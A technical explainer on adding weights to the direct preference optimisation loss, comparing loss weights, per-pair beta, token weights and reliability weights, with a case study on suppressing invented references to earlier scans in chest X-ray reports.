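# Weighting preference pairs in direct preference optimisation to control unwanted behaviours

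## The DPO loss and the places where a weight can enter it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Developers use it to make models more helpful in general, and also to stop a model from producing one particular kind of output, such as an invented reference or a stock phrase, while leaving its other abilities alone.

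Standard DPO weights every preference pair equally, and every token within a response equally. This is often poorly suited to controlling a particular unwanted behaviour, so several research groups have added weights to the loss. They add them at different points in the formula, and the effect of a weight of one half or zero depends on where it enters.

### Preference pairs, the reference model and beta

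Suppose a cooking assistant often mentions earlier conversations that never took place. Someone asks it how long to boil an egg. One response reads "Boil it for seven minutes, then cool it under the tap." Another reads "As I told you yesterday, boil it for seven minutes, then cool it under the tap." An annotator prefers the first, so it is labelled the chosen response and the second the rejected response. The prompt and its two labelled responses form one preference pair.

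A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. DPO compares these probabilities across two copies of the model, one that is trained and a reference model that stays frozen, usually as it was when training began. The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.

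Say that after some training the first egg answer has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model, and the second a quarter as likely. Their log-ratios are 0.69 and −1.39, a difference of 2.08. DPO multiplies this difference by a constant, beta, for which Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. With a beta of 0.1 the result, the margin, is about 0.21. In symbols, with π for the trained model, π₀ for the reference model, x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

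D = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

m = βD

L = −log σ(m)

Here m is the margin, L is the loss for one pair, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two copies of the model are identical at the start, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a margin of 0.21, the loss is 0.59.

The formula comes from the reinforcement-learning objective that DPO replaces, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability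 that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two answers' rewards. The prompt-only term is the same for both answers and cancels, so this probability becomes σ(m). Minimising the DPO loss therefore fits the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the margin can therefore grow even while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls further. A fall in the probability of the chosen response during preference training is called likelihood displacement.

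### The weight already inside the gradient

Training changes the model's parameters step by step against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is:

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales the update according to how well the model already separates the two responses. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a pair that the model has learnt has almost no further influence. At a margin of −3, where the model has moved towards the rejected response, it is about 0.95. Even "unweighted" DPO therefore weights each pair, and the weights change at every step.

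This built-in weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one without the weight. Asked to summarise online forum posts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". Without the weight, nothing limits how far training pushes down the probability of a rejected response.

The reference model also affects these weights, because it appears in the margin. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) call it a "data weight adjuster" in *Pre-DPO*. When the trained model and the reference model start out identical, every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, and the weights diverge only as training proceeds. Pan and colleagues instead used a model that had already gone through preference training as the reference, then restarted training from the original model. The weights then differed between pairs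 from the first step, and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks rose by about 2.5 points on average. Any weight added by hand applies on top of the weight the loss already gives each pair.

### Four kinds of weight

The table sets out four modified losses for a single pair, using D and σ as above.

| Kind of weight | Loss for one pair | Ordinary DPO | Effect of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight, w | −w log σ(βD) | w = 1 | Drops the pair |
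| Per-pair beta, βᵢ | −log σ(βᵢD) | βᵢ = β for every pair | Drops the pair |
| Token weights, vₜ | −log σ(βDᵥ), where Dᵥ is D with each token's log-ratio multiplied by its own vₜ | vₜ = 1 for every token | Removes the token from the comparison and keeps the pair |
| Reliability weight, q | −log [qσ(βD) + (1 − q)σ(−βD)] | q = 1 | Reverses the pair |

**Loss weight.** This is the simplest of the four places to put a weight. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) defines the total loss as a sum over pairs, with each pair's DPO loss multiplied by its own weight w, though its main experiments used only weights of one and zero. A weight of 2 affects the total loss in the same way as including the pair twice in the data. The weight scales the pair's gradient by w at every margin and leaves the shape of the loss unchanged.

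**Per-pair beta.** Like a loss weight of zero, a beta of zero drops the pair, because the loss then stays at log 2 whatever the model does. Nonzero betas act differently from loss weights. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *SP^2DPO* that no set of fixed loss weights can in general reproduce the effect of different betas. The reason is that the push on D has size βᵢσ(−βᵢD), so the ratio between two pairs' pushes depends on D. When D is 0, at the start of training, a pair with a beta of 0.3 pushes three times as hard as one with the usual 0.1. Once D has reached 10 for both, it pushes only about half as hard, and at 30 less than a hundredth as hard. Giving the first pair a loss weight of 3 instead would keep the ratio at three throughout.

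Beta thus has two effects, which *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates. It scales the gradient, whose size with respect to D is β/2 at the start of training. It also sets how large D must become before a pair has little further influence on training. The built-in weight falls to 0.05 when D is 30 for a beta of 0.1, but only when D is 300 for a beta of 0.01. This helps explain why papers disagree about the effect of a small beta. Pan and colleagues warn that it constrains the model too little, while He and colleagues write that it ties the model more closely to the reference. Either can happen, depending on whether training runs long enough, with large enough steps, for the built-in weights to become small. Kruzhilov trained a model of four billion parameters using plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and found that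 the model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate beta. The KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, while at very small values the model hardly moved. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients, partly hide beta's effect on the gradient's size.

The idea of a separate beta for each pair goes back at least to *β-DPO* (2024), which warned that it might make training unstable and used one beta per batch instead. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises this choice because the quality of a single pair then no longer determines its beta. It sets beta separately for each pair.

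**Token weights** apply to parts of a response. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) labelled each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the fault they wanted to remove, and multiplied the log-probabilities of the irrelevant passages by a number γ between 0 and 1. In the egg example, a γ of 0 leaves only "As I told you yesterday" in the comparison. The words about boiling still serve as context, but the loss no longer pushes their own probabilities up or down. Other schemes set the weights without such labels. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that earlier methods relied on a token's position or on a separately trained model. They propose asking the language model itself to compare the two responses, then taking the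 weights from its attention, which records the tokens it draws on.

Token weights multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by its own factor but otherwise leave the gradient's form unchanged. They also change the margin, and therefore the built-in weight on the whole pair. If every token in both responses has the same weight c, this is exactly equivalent to setting that pair's beta to cβ. If the weights are unequal, the original derivation no longer applies, because the weighted sum is no longer the logarithm of a ratio between two probability distributions over responses. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) accept this in *GAW-PO* and treat the weighted loss as a substitute objective.

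**Reliability weight.** If an annotator labels a pair the wrong way round, dropping the pair avoids the damage, while reversing it also recovers the information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) allows for both by using a weight that represents the probability that the label is correct. When the weight is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. At one half, the two terms inside the logarithm always add up to one half, so the loss is constant and the pair has no effect on training. Below one half the gradient reverses, and at zero the model trains on the pair as though the labels had been swapped.

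The other kinds of weight remove material from training when set to zero, so copying a zero from one method to another could turn an ignored pair into a reversed one. A negative loss weight is not a substitute for reversing a pair, because it trains the model to increase the original loss without limit. Its gradient grows as the model moves in that direction, whereas the gradient from a properly reversed pair becomes small once the model has learnt it.

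Reliability values between one half and 1 mainly reduce the influence of pairs that the model currently ranks against the label, which ordinary DPO weights most heavily. With a reliability of 0.9, the factor that replaces σ(−m) is 0.40 at a margin of 0, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. At a margin of −3 it is 0.26, compared with 0.95. An older method, conservative DPO, looks similar but averages the losses of the original and reversed pairs instead of the probabilities. Kruzhilov's comparison of the gradients shows that an equal mixture of the two losses pulls the margin back towards zero. This keeps the pair near the reference model, whereas a reliability weight of one half would give the pair no gradient.

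### Harmless content in rejected responses

The second egg answer contains a five-word fault followed by good advice. Rejected responses are often like this, especially when someone has made the chosen response by editing out the fault. Banerjee and colleagues wanted to stop a model that writes chest X-ray reports from referring to earlier scans it had never received. They used GPT-4 to label the 107,237 lines of their training reports, and it marked 58,178 (54 per cent) as unrelated to earlier scans. The labelling was imperfect, and a keyword search found that 10,583 of those lines contained a term that suggests a comparison. Even without them, more than two-fifths of the lines were harmless.

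Banerjee and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO penalises all the tokens of such a response, but this is fully true only of tokens after the first difference between the two responses. Where both responses open with the same words, those words have the same context and the same gradient, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. In the egg pair the fault comes first, so the pushes on the shared advice do not cancel this way. Training raises the probability of "boil it for seven minutes" as an opening and lowers the probability of the same words after "As I told you yesterday". Both pushes act on the same parameters, and the downward one can make the model worse at giving the advice itself.

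In a worked example from Dutulescu and colleagues, the task was to give a total travel time in a structured data format. The rejected response left out the border delays, gave the total as text instead of a number, and added an unrequested field. Its brackets and general layout were correct, and a model that learnt to avoid them would become worse at structured output. The researchers' method compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and it put low weights on the layout and higher weights on the errors.

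Some evidence suggests that the damage is real. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO at a series of betas from 0.2 down to 0.002 and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The average peaked at a beta of about 0.02, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all its ability. With their token weights, the model scored best at 0.002, averaging 47.8. But a control run that gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, still averaged 45.7. Much of the harm therefore came from the size of the downward push on rejected tokens, and less of it from which tokens were pushed down.

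### Suppression and retained performance

An experiment that aims to remove one behaviour needs two measurements. Suppression is the fall in how often the unwanted output appears, compared with the model before training. For the egg assistant, it would be the fall in the share of answers that mention an imaginary earlier conversation. Retained performance is the trained model's score on tasks unrelated to that output, such as giving correct cooking advice. Banerjee and colleagues evaluated their model in the same way, asking whether it made fewer references to earlier scans and whether its reports remained as clinically accurate.

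Neither figure means much alone, because a model that returns an empty page has perfect suppression and a model unchanged by training has perfect retained performance. The training loss cannot replace either measure. Kruzhilov found runs with different betas and nearly identical loss curves, even though one model had moved several times as far from the reference as the other.

Both figures are also needed at every weight tested, because the results at the two ends of a range do not determine the results between them. In the X-ray experiment, the original model's reports averaged 1.34 lines that mentioned an earlier scan. Ordinary DPO, with a γ of 1, cut this to 0.42, and ignoring the irrelevant lines, with a γ of 0, cut it to 0.39. The intermediate weight of 0.5 gave the lowest average, 0.28, but also the worst score on RadGraph-F1, an automatic measure of how well the clinical content of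 a generated report matches the radiologist's. That score was 0.201 before training, 0.194 and 0.197 at the two ends, and 0.175 at the intermediate weight.

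## What a weight on a whole pair changes during training

Tripling a pair's loss weight triples its gradient at any given margin, but may not increase its influence on the finished model. If the model can satisfy every pair at once and training runs long enough, any fixed positive loss weights lead towards the same solution as unweighted training. Preference training usually stops well before that point, so loss weights do matter in practice, and how much they matter depends on the length of training. Giving each pair its own beta changes both the path of training and the final solution, and the two changes can go in opposite directions.

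### DPO as logistic regression

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the language model with a linear approximation around its starting point. If Δθ is the change in the parameters since training began, the margin of pair i is roughly

mᵢ ≈ ⟨Φᵢ, Δθ⟩, where Φᵢ = β[∇ log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − ∇ log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)]

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, and the gradients are taken at the start of training. The vector Φᵢ points in the direction that raises the pair's margin fastest. With this approximation, the DPO loss becomes log(1 + e^−⟨Φᵢ, Δθ⟩), which is the loss of logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes of examples with a linear rule.

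The analysis assumes that the pairs are separable, meaning that some Δθ gives every pair a positive margin. This holds whenever the vectors Φᵢ are linearly independent, which is often the case for a model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of pairs. It fails if the data contain the same pair labelled both ways, because no Δθ can make both a margin and its negative positive.

On separable data the loss has no minimum. Doubling a Δθ that satisfies every pair always lowers the loss, so Δθ keeps growing and only its direction can settle. Sasaki and Sato applied a known result about logistic regression to show that this direction tends to that of the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a Δθ of a given length. The pairs that determine this solution, called support pairs, all have that smallest margin. For two versions of GPT-2, a small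 language model, trained on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato calculated that at most 14 pairs could be support pairs in one version and at most 11 in the other.

### Why fixed loss weights fade

Suppose each pair now has a positive loss weight wᵢ. At a large margin, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is almost equal to e⁻ᵐ, so the pair's weighted loss is about

wᵢ e^(−mᵢ) = e^−(mᵢ − ln wᵢ)

The weight has the same effect as subtracting ln wᵢ from the margin. Even a weight of 100 subtracts only 4.6, however large the margin has become. Now write Δθ as a length R times a direction u. The pair with the smallest shifted margin dominates the total loss, so for a large R the best direction comes close to maximising the smallest value of

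⟨Φᵢ, u⟩ − (ln wᵢ)/R

As R grows the second term vanishes, which leaves the maximum-margin problem without weights.

This argument concerns the best direction at each length. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the corresponding result for gradient descent on a linear model with an exponential loss. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

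(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the maximum margin, and every weight lies between 1/M and M before the weights are scaled to add up to one. The KL term measures how far the weights differ from p*, the examples' shares in the maximum-margin solution. Weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches that solution but don't change the solution itself. Training approaches it fastest when the hardest examples to satisfy have the heaviest weights. Convergence is slow with any weights, because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

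The weights' effect on the direction of Δθ fades during training, as an example with two pairs shows. The pairs have loss weights of 1 and 0.1, and their vectors Φ are equally long and at right angles, so training on one pair doesn't change the other's margin. Under continuous gradient descent, each margin m follows m + eᵐ = 1 + wτ, where w is the pair's weight and τ is training time in suitable units. The margins are 0.44 and 0.05 at τ = 1, a ratio of about nine. They are 6.9 and 4.6 at τ = 1,000, and 13.8 and 11.5 at τ = 1,000,000. The difference approaches ln 10, or about 2.3, while the ratio, which sets the direction of Δθ, approaches one.

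A pair with a weight of zero would stay at a margin of zero throughout training. With an intermediate loss weight, the result moves closer to that of ordinary DPO as training continues, so after long training a weight of 0.01 has nearly the same effect as a weight of 1 when compared with a weight of 0. Dropping a pair, by contrast, has a lasting effect if it was a support pair.

The experiments that prompted this theory tested classifiers rather than models trained on preference pairs. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) no clear relationship remained. They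 also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights its answers took more than 100 epochs to stabilise.

Byrd and Lipton found the same fading with the adaptive optimiser Adam, which the theory does not cover, and when they deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the images. The mislabelled training data remained separable because the network could memorise the wrong labels. Some of the weights' effect survived under L2 regularisation, which fits the derivation because penalising large parameters stops R from growing. Removing examples of one class also had a lasting effect, and loss weights meant to compensate for the removal did not. Deleting nine-tenths of the pairs of some type therefore differs from giving them all a weight of 0.1.

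Adjusting the weights during training does not help either if they eventually settle at fixed values. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the analysis to such weights.

Loss weights have a lasting effect where the data conflict. Suppose the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, with a weight of 3 on one label and 1 on the other. The combined loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, and further training does not move the margin from there. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

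Disagreement among annotators does not always produce such a conflict. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the ideal case in which the true share of people preferring each response is known. If those shares follow the Bradley–Terry model, one set of rewards can fit every comparison, and the best model need not depend on how often each response appears in the data. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits every comparison, and the frequencies affect the compromise. Loss weights would act the same way, since they multiply the same terms as the frequencies do.

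### Where preference training stops

Developers usually run DPO for one to three epochs. Sasaki and Sato measured how far the built-in weights, σ(−m), had diverged by then. For each of 1,000 pairs, they added up the weight over training, then calculated the top tenth's share of the total. If all pairs had equal totals, this share would be 10 per cent.

| Model | After one epoch | Later in training |
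|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% after 100 epochs, 39.6% after 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% after 100 epochs, 43.7% after 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% after two epochs, 52.5% after three |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% after two epochs, 43.8% after three |

In the linear approximation, the total change in the parameters is the sum of the vectors Φᵢ, each multiplied by its pair's loss weight and its accumulated built-in weight. After one epoch the accumulated built-in weights are nearly equal, so a pair with a loss weight of 3 contributes about three times as much as a similar pair with a loss weight of 1. Later, the heavily weighted pair has a larger margin and therefore a smaller built-in weight, which partly offsets its larger loss weight.

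The two larger models took three epochs to reach a concentration that GPT-2 reached in about a thousand, so the weights' effect could begin to fade within an ordinary training run. But the runs used no added loss weights, and a high concentration does not show that a model is close to the maximum-margin solution. A few epochs are unlikely to bring it there, because the bound shrinks only as 1/log t.

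The theory's limit also requires the parameters to move without bound, but its linear approximation is reliable only near the starting point. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. The maximum-margin result is therefore better evidence that loss weights tend to lose influence as training continues than of where a real model will end up.

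Approaching the limit may be undesirable anyway. In a training run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses widened from 11.7 after one epoch to 128.6 after 1,000. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### Per-pair beta changes the solution as well as the path

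To prove that fixed loss weights cannot reproduce per-pair betas, He and colleagues compare the factors that multiply each pair's gradient. These are βᵢσ(−βᵢD) for a pair with its own beta, and wᵢβσ(−βD) for one with a loss weight wᵢ and a common beta, written β. For the two to match, the weight must be

wᵢ = βᵢσ(−βᵢD) / [βσ(−βD)]

Unless βᵢ equals β, the right-hand side changes with D, which changes during training, so a fixed weight can match it at one value of D but not throughout training. Recalculating the weight at every step, and treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, could reproduce the per-pair beta exactly.

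A pair's built-in weight, σ(−βD), falls to 0.1 when βD equals ln 9, or about 2.2. For a pair with a beta of 0.3, D is then 7.3, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 1,500 times what they were under the reference model. For a pair with a beta of 0.1, D is 22 and the odds are about 3.5 billion times what they were.

The next table shows how D changes over time for three pairs under the same simplified conditions as before, where the gradient differences are equally long and at right angles to each other. The time units are arbitrary.

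| Training time | Loss weight 1, beta 0.1 | Loss weight 3, beta 0.1 | Loss weight 1, beta 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 30.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 115.1 | 126.1 | 45.7 |

A loss weight of 3 and a beta of 0.3 give identical gradients at the start. The pair with the larger loss weight stays ahead of the ordinary pair, but its D goes from being almost three times as large to only 10 per cent larger. The pair with the larger beta also leads at first, but the ordinary pair overtakes it when both have a D of about 10.7, and eventually has a D almost three times as large.

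The maximum-margin problem gives the same answer. Its solution is the direction of the smallest Δθ that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Because the margin is βᵢDᵢ, each pair must satisfy

Dᵢ ≥ 1/βᵢ

A pair with a beta of 0.1 must reach a D of 10, while one with a beta of 0.3 must reach only 3.3. Giving pairs different betas therefore changes the solution, but using a single beta for all pairs leaves its direction unchanged because every requirement scales equally.

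In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved a closely related theorem for linear classifiers with two classes. Loss weights did not affect the limit, but multipliers inside the logistic function did, giving the class with the smaller multiplier the larger margin. They noted that such a multiplier acts exactly like a loss weight at the start of training. A small multiplier intended to help a rare class therefore holds that class back at first.

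In an image-recognition test with some rare classes, a neural network with ordinary training reached 71.9 per cent accuracy on balanced data. Loss weights raised this only to 72.6 per cent, while inside multipliers raised it to 79.6. Adding constants to the network's outputs raised it to 80.8 per cent, although by the theorem the effect of that adjustment should also disappear in the limit. The linear limit was evidently a poor guide to which method would work best in a network trained for a finite time.

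A high beta therefore gives a pair priority early in preference training but less weight later. He et al. assign higher betas to pairs with larger and more certain differences in quality. This should favour those pairs in a short run, but in a long one they could finish with smaller gaps between the preferred and rejected responses than pairs judged less important.

### Whether a larger beta means stronger or gentler training

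Published descriptions of beta contradict one another. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) warns that a low beta lets the model move away from its starting point more aggressively. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) likewise assumes that a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference. But He et al. associate larger betas with stronger updates, and Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure".

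These descriptions apply to different stages of training, because a larger beta moves the model faster at first but stops it sooner. In the table above, a beta of 0.3 looks stronger than a beta of 0.1 until D reaches about 10.7, and gentler after that.

With an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, tripling one beta for the whole dataset barely changes the first steps. The main remaining effect is the earlier stopping, which makes a larger beta look gentler. With per-pair betas, the optimiser rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so a pair with a beta of 0.3 still starts with three times the influence of a similar pair with a beta of 0.1. The description by He and colleagues fits per-pair betas better than a change in a single global beta.

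Comparisons of global betas mostly fit the gentler reading. In the citation experiments, the model's citations gradually got worse as beta rose from 0.1 to 0.5, which the researchers attributed to the model's difficulty in moving away from its earlier answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that two seven-billion-parameter models generally improved on an instruction-following benchmark as beta fell, until beta became too small.

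Pollanen's own results are harder to interpret because Pollanen does not specify whether the reported margins include the factor beta. After 200 steps, the final margin of Mistral-7B was 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005 and 8.3 at a beta of 0.1, with a dip in between. If these margins include beta, D fell from 2,800 to 83, and the larger beta held the model much closer to the reference. If they don't, D rose from 1.4 to 8.3. Comparing betas requires reporting D itself, because the same value of a margin that includes beta represents different amounts of change at different betas.

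Pollanen also tested whether lowering beta partway through training undoes the effects of a higher beta. Across five repetitions, models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 did worse on three logic questions than models trained for only 200 steps, all at 0.01. Pollanen attributes the worse results to the steps at the higher beta. But the first group also trained for twice as long, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of beta from that of extra training. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would have been the natural comparison.

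*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes a larger beta as making the loss sharper, which is compatible with the other two descriptions. The built-in weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over a range of about 44 in D when beta is 0.1, and about 15 when beta is 0.3. With a very large beta, a pair would push the model at almost full strength if the model had moved towards the rejected response, and hardly at all if it had moved towards the chosen one.

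Some of the disagreement is only about notation. In the standard derivation of DPO, beta multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger beta means a stronger penalty. Chen and colleagues write the penalty's coefficient as 1/β, so increasing beta weakens it. The meaning of a recommendation to raise or lower beta therefore depends on the formula it refers to.

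## Invented references to earlier scans in chest X-ray reports

Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's previous one, so their reports often contain phrases such as "heart size unchanged". More than 76 per cent of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, referred to an earlier examination, according to a count cited by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. A language model trained on these reports learns such phrases as a matter of style and produces them even when it receives a single scan and nothing to compare it with.

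Radiologists have to find and remove the invented comparisons, and missing one could harm a patient, for example if a false "stable" delays treatment. A comparison can also replace a finding. A reader told only that "cardiac size is unchanged" can't tell whether the heart is enlarged. Banerjee and colleagues used DPO to suppress these comparisons and tested three token weights.

### How GPT-4's edits became preference pairs

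Banerjee and colleagues joined an image encoder to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained the combination on MIMIC-CXR. They used the trained model both as the starting point for DPO and as the reference model. They took 20,000 training reports containing "compar", as in "compared", and had GPT-4 label every line.

GPT-4 left a line unchanged if it found no comparison. If a line contained both a comparison and information about the current scan, GPT-4 rewrote it, so "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It marked a line for deletion if it contained only a comparison, such as "No change from prior image". The original report became the rejected response and the edited report the chosen one. After discarding malformed answers and empty reports, the researchers had 19,806 preference pairs.

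GPT-4 rewrote 37,591 lines and deleted 11,468, but it left many comparisons in place. A keyword search found comparison terms in 58,512 lines before the editing and 23,169 afterwards, a fall of 60 per cent. GPT-4 had wrongly passed some of the remaining lines as free of comparisons, but it had rewritten more than half of them (12,586). In one rewritten line, it removed "as compared to prior chest radiograph" but kept "increased opacity". About a third of the rewritten lines, which DPO treats as examples of good reporting, therefore still contained a comparison term.

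### The loss and a worked example

The weighted loss gives full weight to the lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted and a weight of γ, which is 1 in ordinary DPO, to those it left alone. Write Dₑ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio on the edited lines, and Dᵤ for the same difference on the untouched lines. The loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(β[Dₑ + γDᵤ])

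In a made-up preference pair, the rejected report reads "The lungs are clear. The heart has grown since the last scan. There is no fracture." The chosen report is the same except that its middle sentence is "The heart is enlarged." After some training, the log-ratios might be as follows.

| Line | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (untouched) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Heart (edited) | 2.0 | −4.0 | 6 |
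| Fracture (untouched) | 1.0 | −3.0 | 4 |

The line about the lungs comes before the edit, so it cancels for any value of γ, but the line about fractures comes after the edit and does not cancel. Dₑ is 6 and Dᵤ is 4. The next table uses a beta of 0.1, as Banerjee and colleagues did. "Push" means the built-in weight on the pair, σ(−m), multiplied by the line's token weight.

| γ | Weighted difference | Margin | Push on the heart line | Push on the fracture line |
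|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0 |

Lowering γ weakens the gradient on the fracture line and slightly strengthens it on the heart line, because the pair now has a smaller margin and so a larger built-in weight. All the values for 0.5 lie between those for 0 and 1. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradient for 0.5 is the average of the other two. The loss itself has no term that favours the middle setting, though the results after training can still fall in a different order from the gradients.

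### Results for the three weights

Banerjee and colleagues tested the models on 1,383 studies, each consisting of one examination and its report. They also tested a control that they had trained on the edited reports with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses. They counted comparisons by searching for 43 word fragments that radiologists had helped them choose. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

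| Model | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 (1.25–1.44) | 51.6% (49.0–54.2) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.28 (1.20–1.37) | 56.0% (53.4–58.6) |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 (0.38–0.48) | 27.4% (25.1–29.8) |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 (0.25–0.33) | 20.9% (18.8–23.1) |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 (0.35–0.44) | 25.2% (23.0–27.6) |

The intermediate weight cut the number of lines with a comparison by a factor of 4.8. The share of reports with any comparison fell by a factor of only about 2.5, because many reports lost some comparisons but kept others. Radiologists who have to check each report for invented comparisons would probably care more about the second figure.

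The keyword search is a rough measure. It includes the fragments "lower" and "change", so it would count a harmless mention of the left lower lobe or of degenerative changes. Radiologists also checked 165 generated reports. The search matched their count in 135 of these, and it flagged an average of 0.76 lines per report, compared with the radiologists' 0.63.

The researchers measured clinical accuracy with RadGraph-F1 (higher is better) and RadCliQ (lower is better), a score designed to reflect radiologists' opinions. They scored each generated report against the radiologist's original and against a version that GPT-4 had edited to remove comparisons with earlier scans.

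| Model | RadGraph-F1, original | RadGraph-F1, edited | RadCliQ, original | RadCliQ, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.201 (0.191–0.212) | 0.192 (0.183–0.203) | 1.39 (1.34–1.44) | 1.38 (1.33–1.43) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.260 (0.252–0.269) | 0.252 (0.244–0.261) | 1.01 (0.98–1.05) | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.194 (0.186–0.202) | 0.193 (0.185–0.201) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 1.28 (1.25–1.33) |
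| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.175 (0.167–0.182) | 0.176 (0.168–0.183) | 1.42 (1.38–1.46) | 1.36 (1.32–1.40) |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.197 (0.188–0.206) | 0.195 (0.186–0.204) | 1.36 (1.32–1.40) | 1.32 (1.27–1.36) |

The model trained with a γ of 0.5 was the least accurate of the three DPO models on all four measures. Its intervals on RadGraph-F1 do not overlap with those of the other two. The evidence is weaker on RadCliQ, where this model scored slightly better than the original model when measured against the edited reports.

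The models with the lowest and highest γ performed similarly in both suppression and accuracy. Ordinary DPO did no measurable damage to clinical accuracy, although concern about such damage had led Banerjee and colleagues to introduce γ. It also had the best RadCliQ scores of the three models, so there was little damage for ignoring the harmless lines to prevent.

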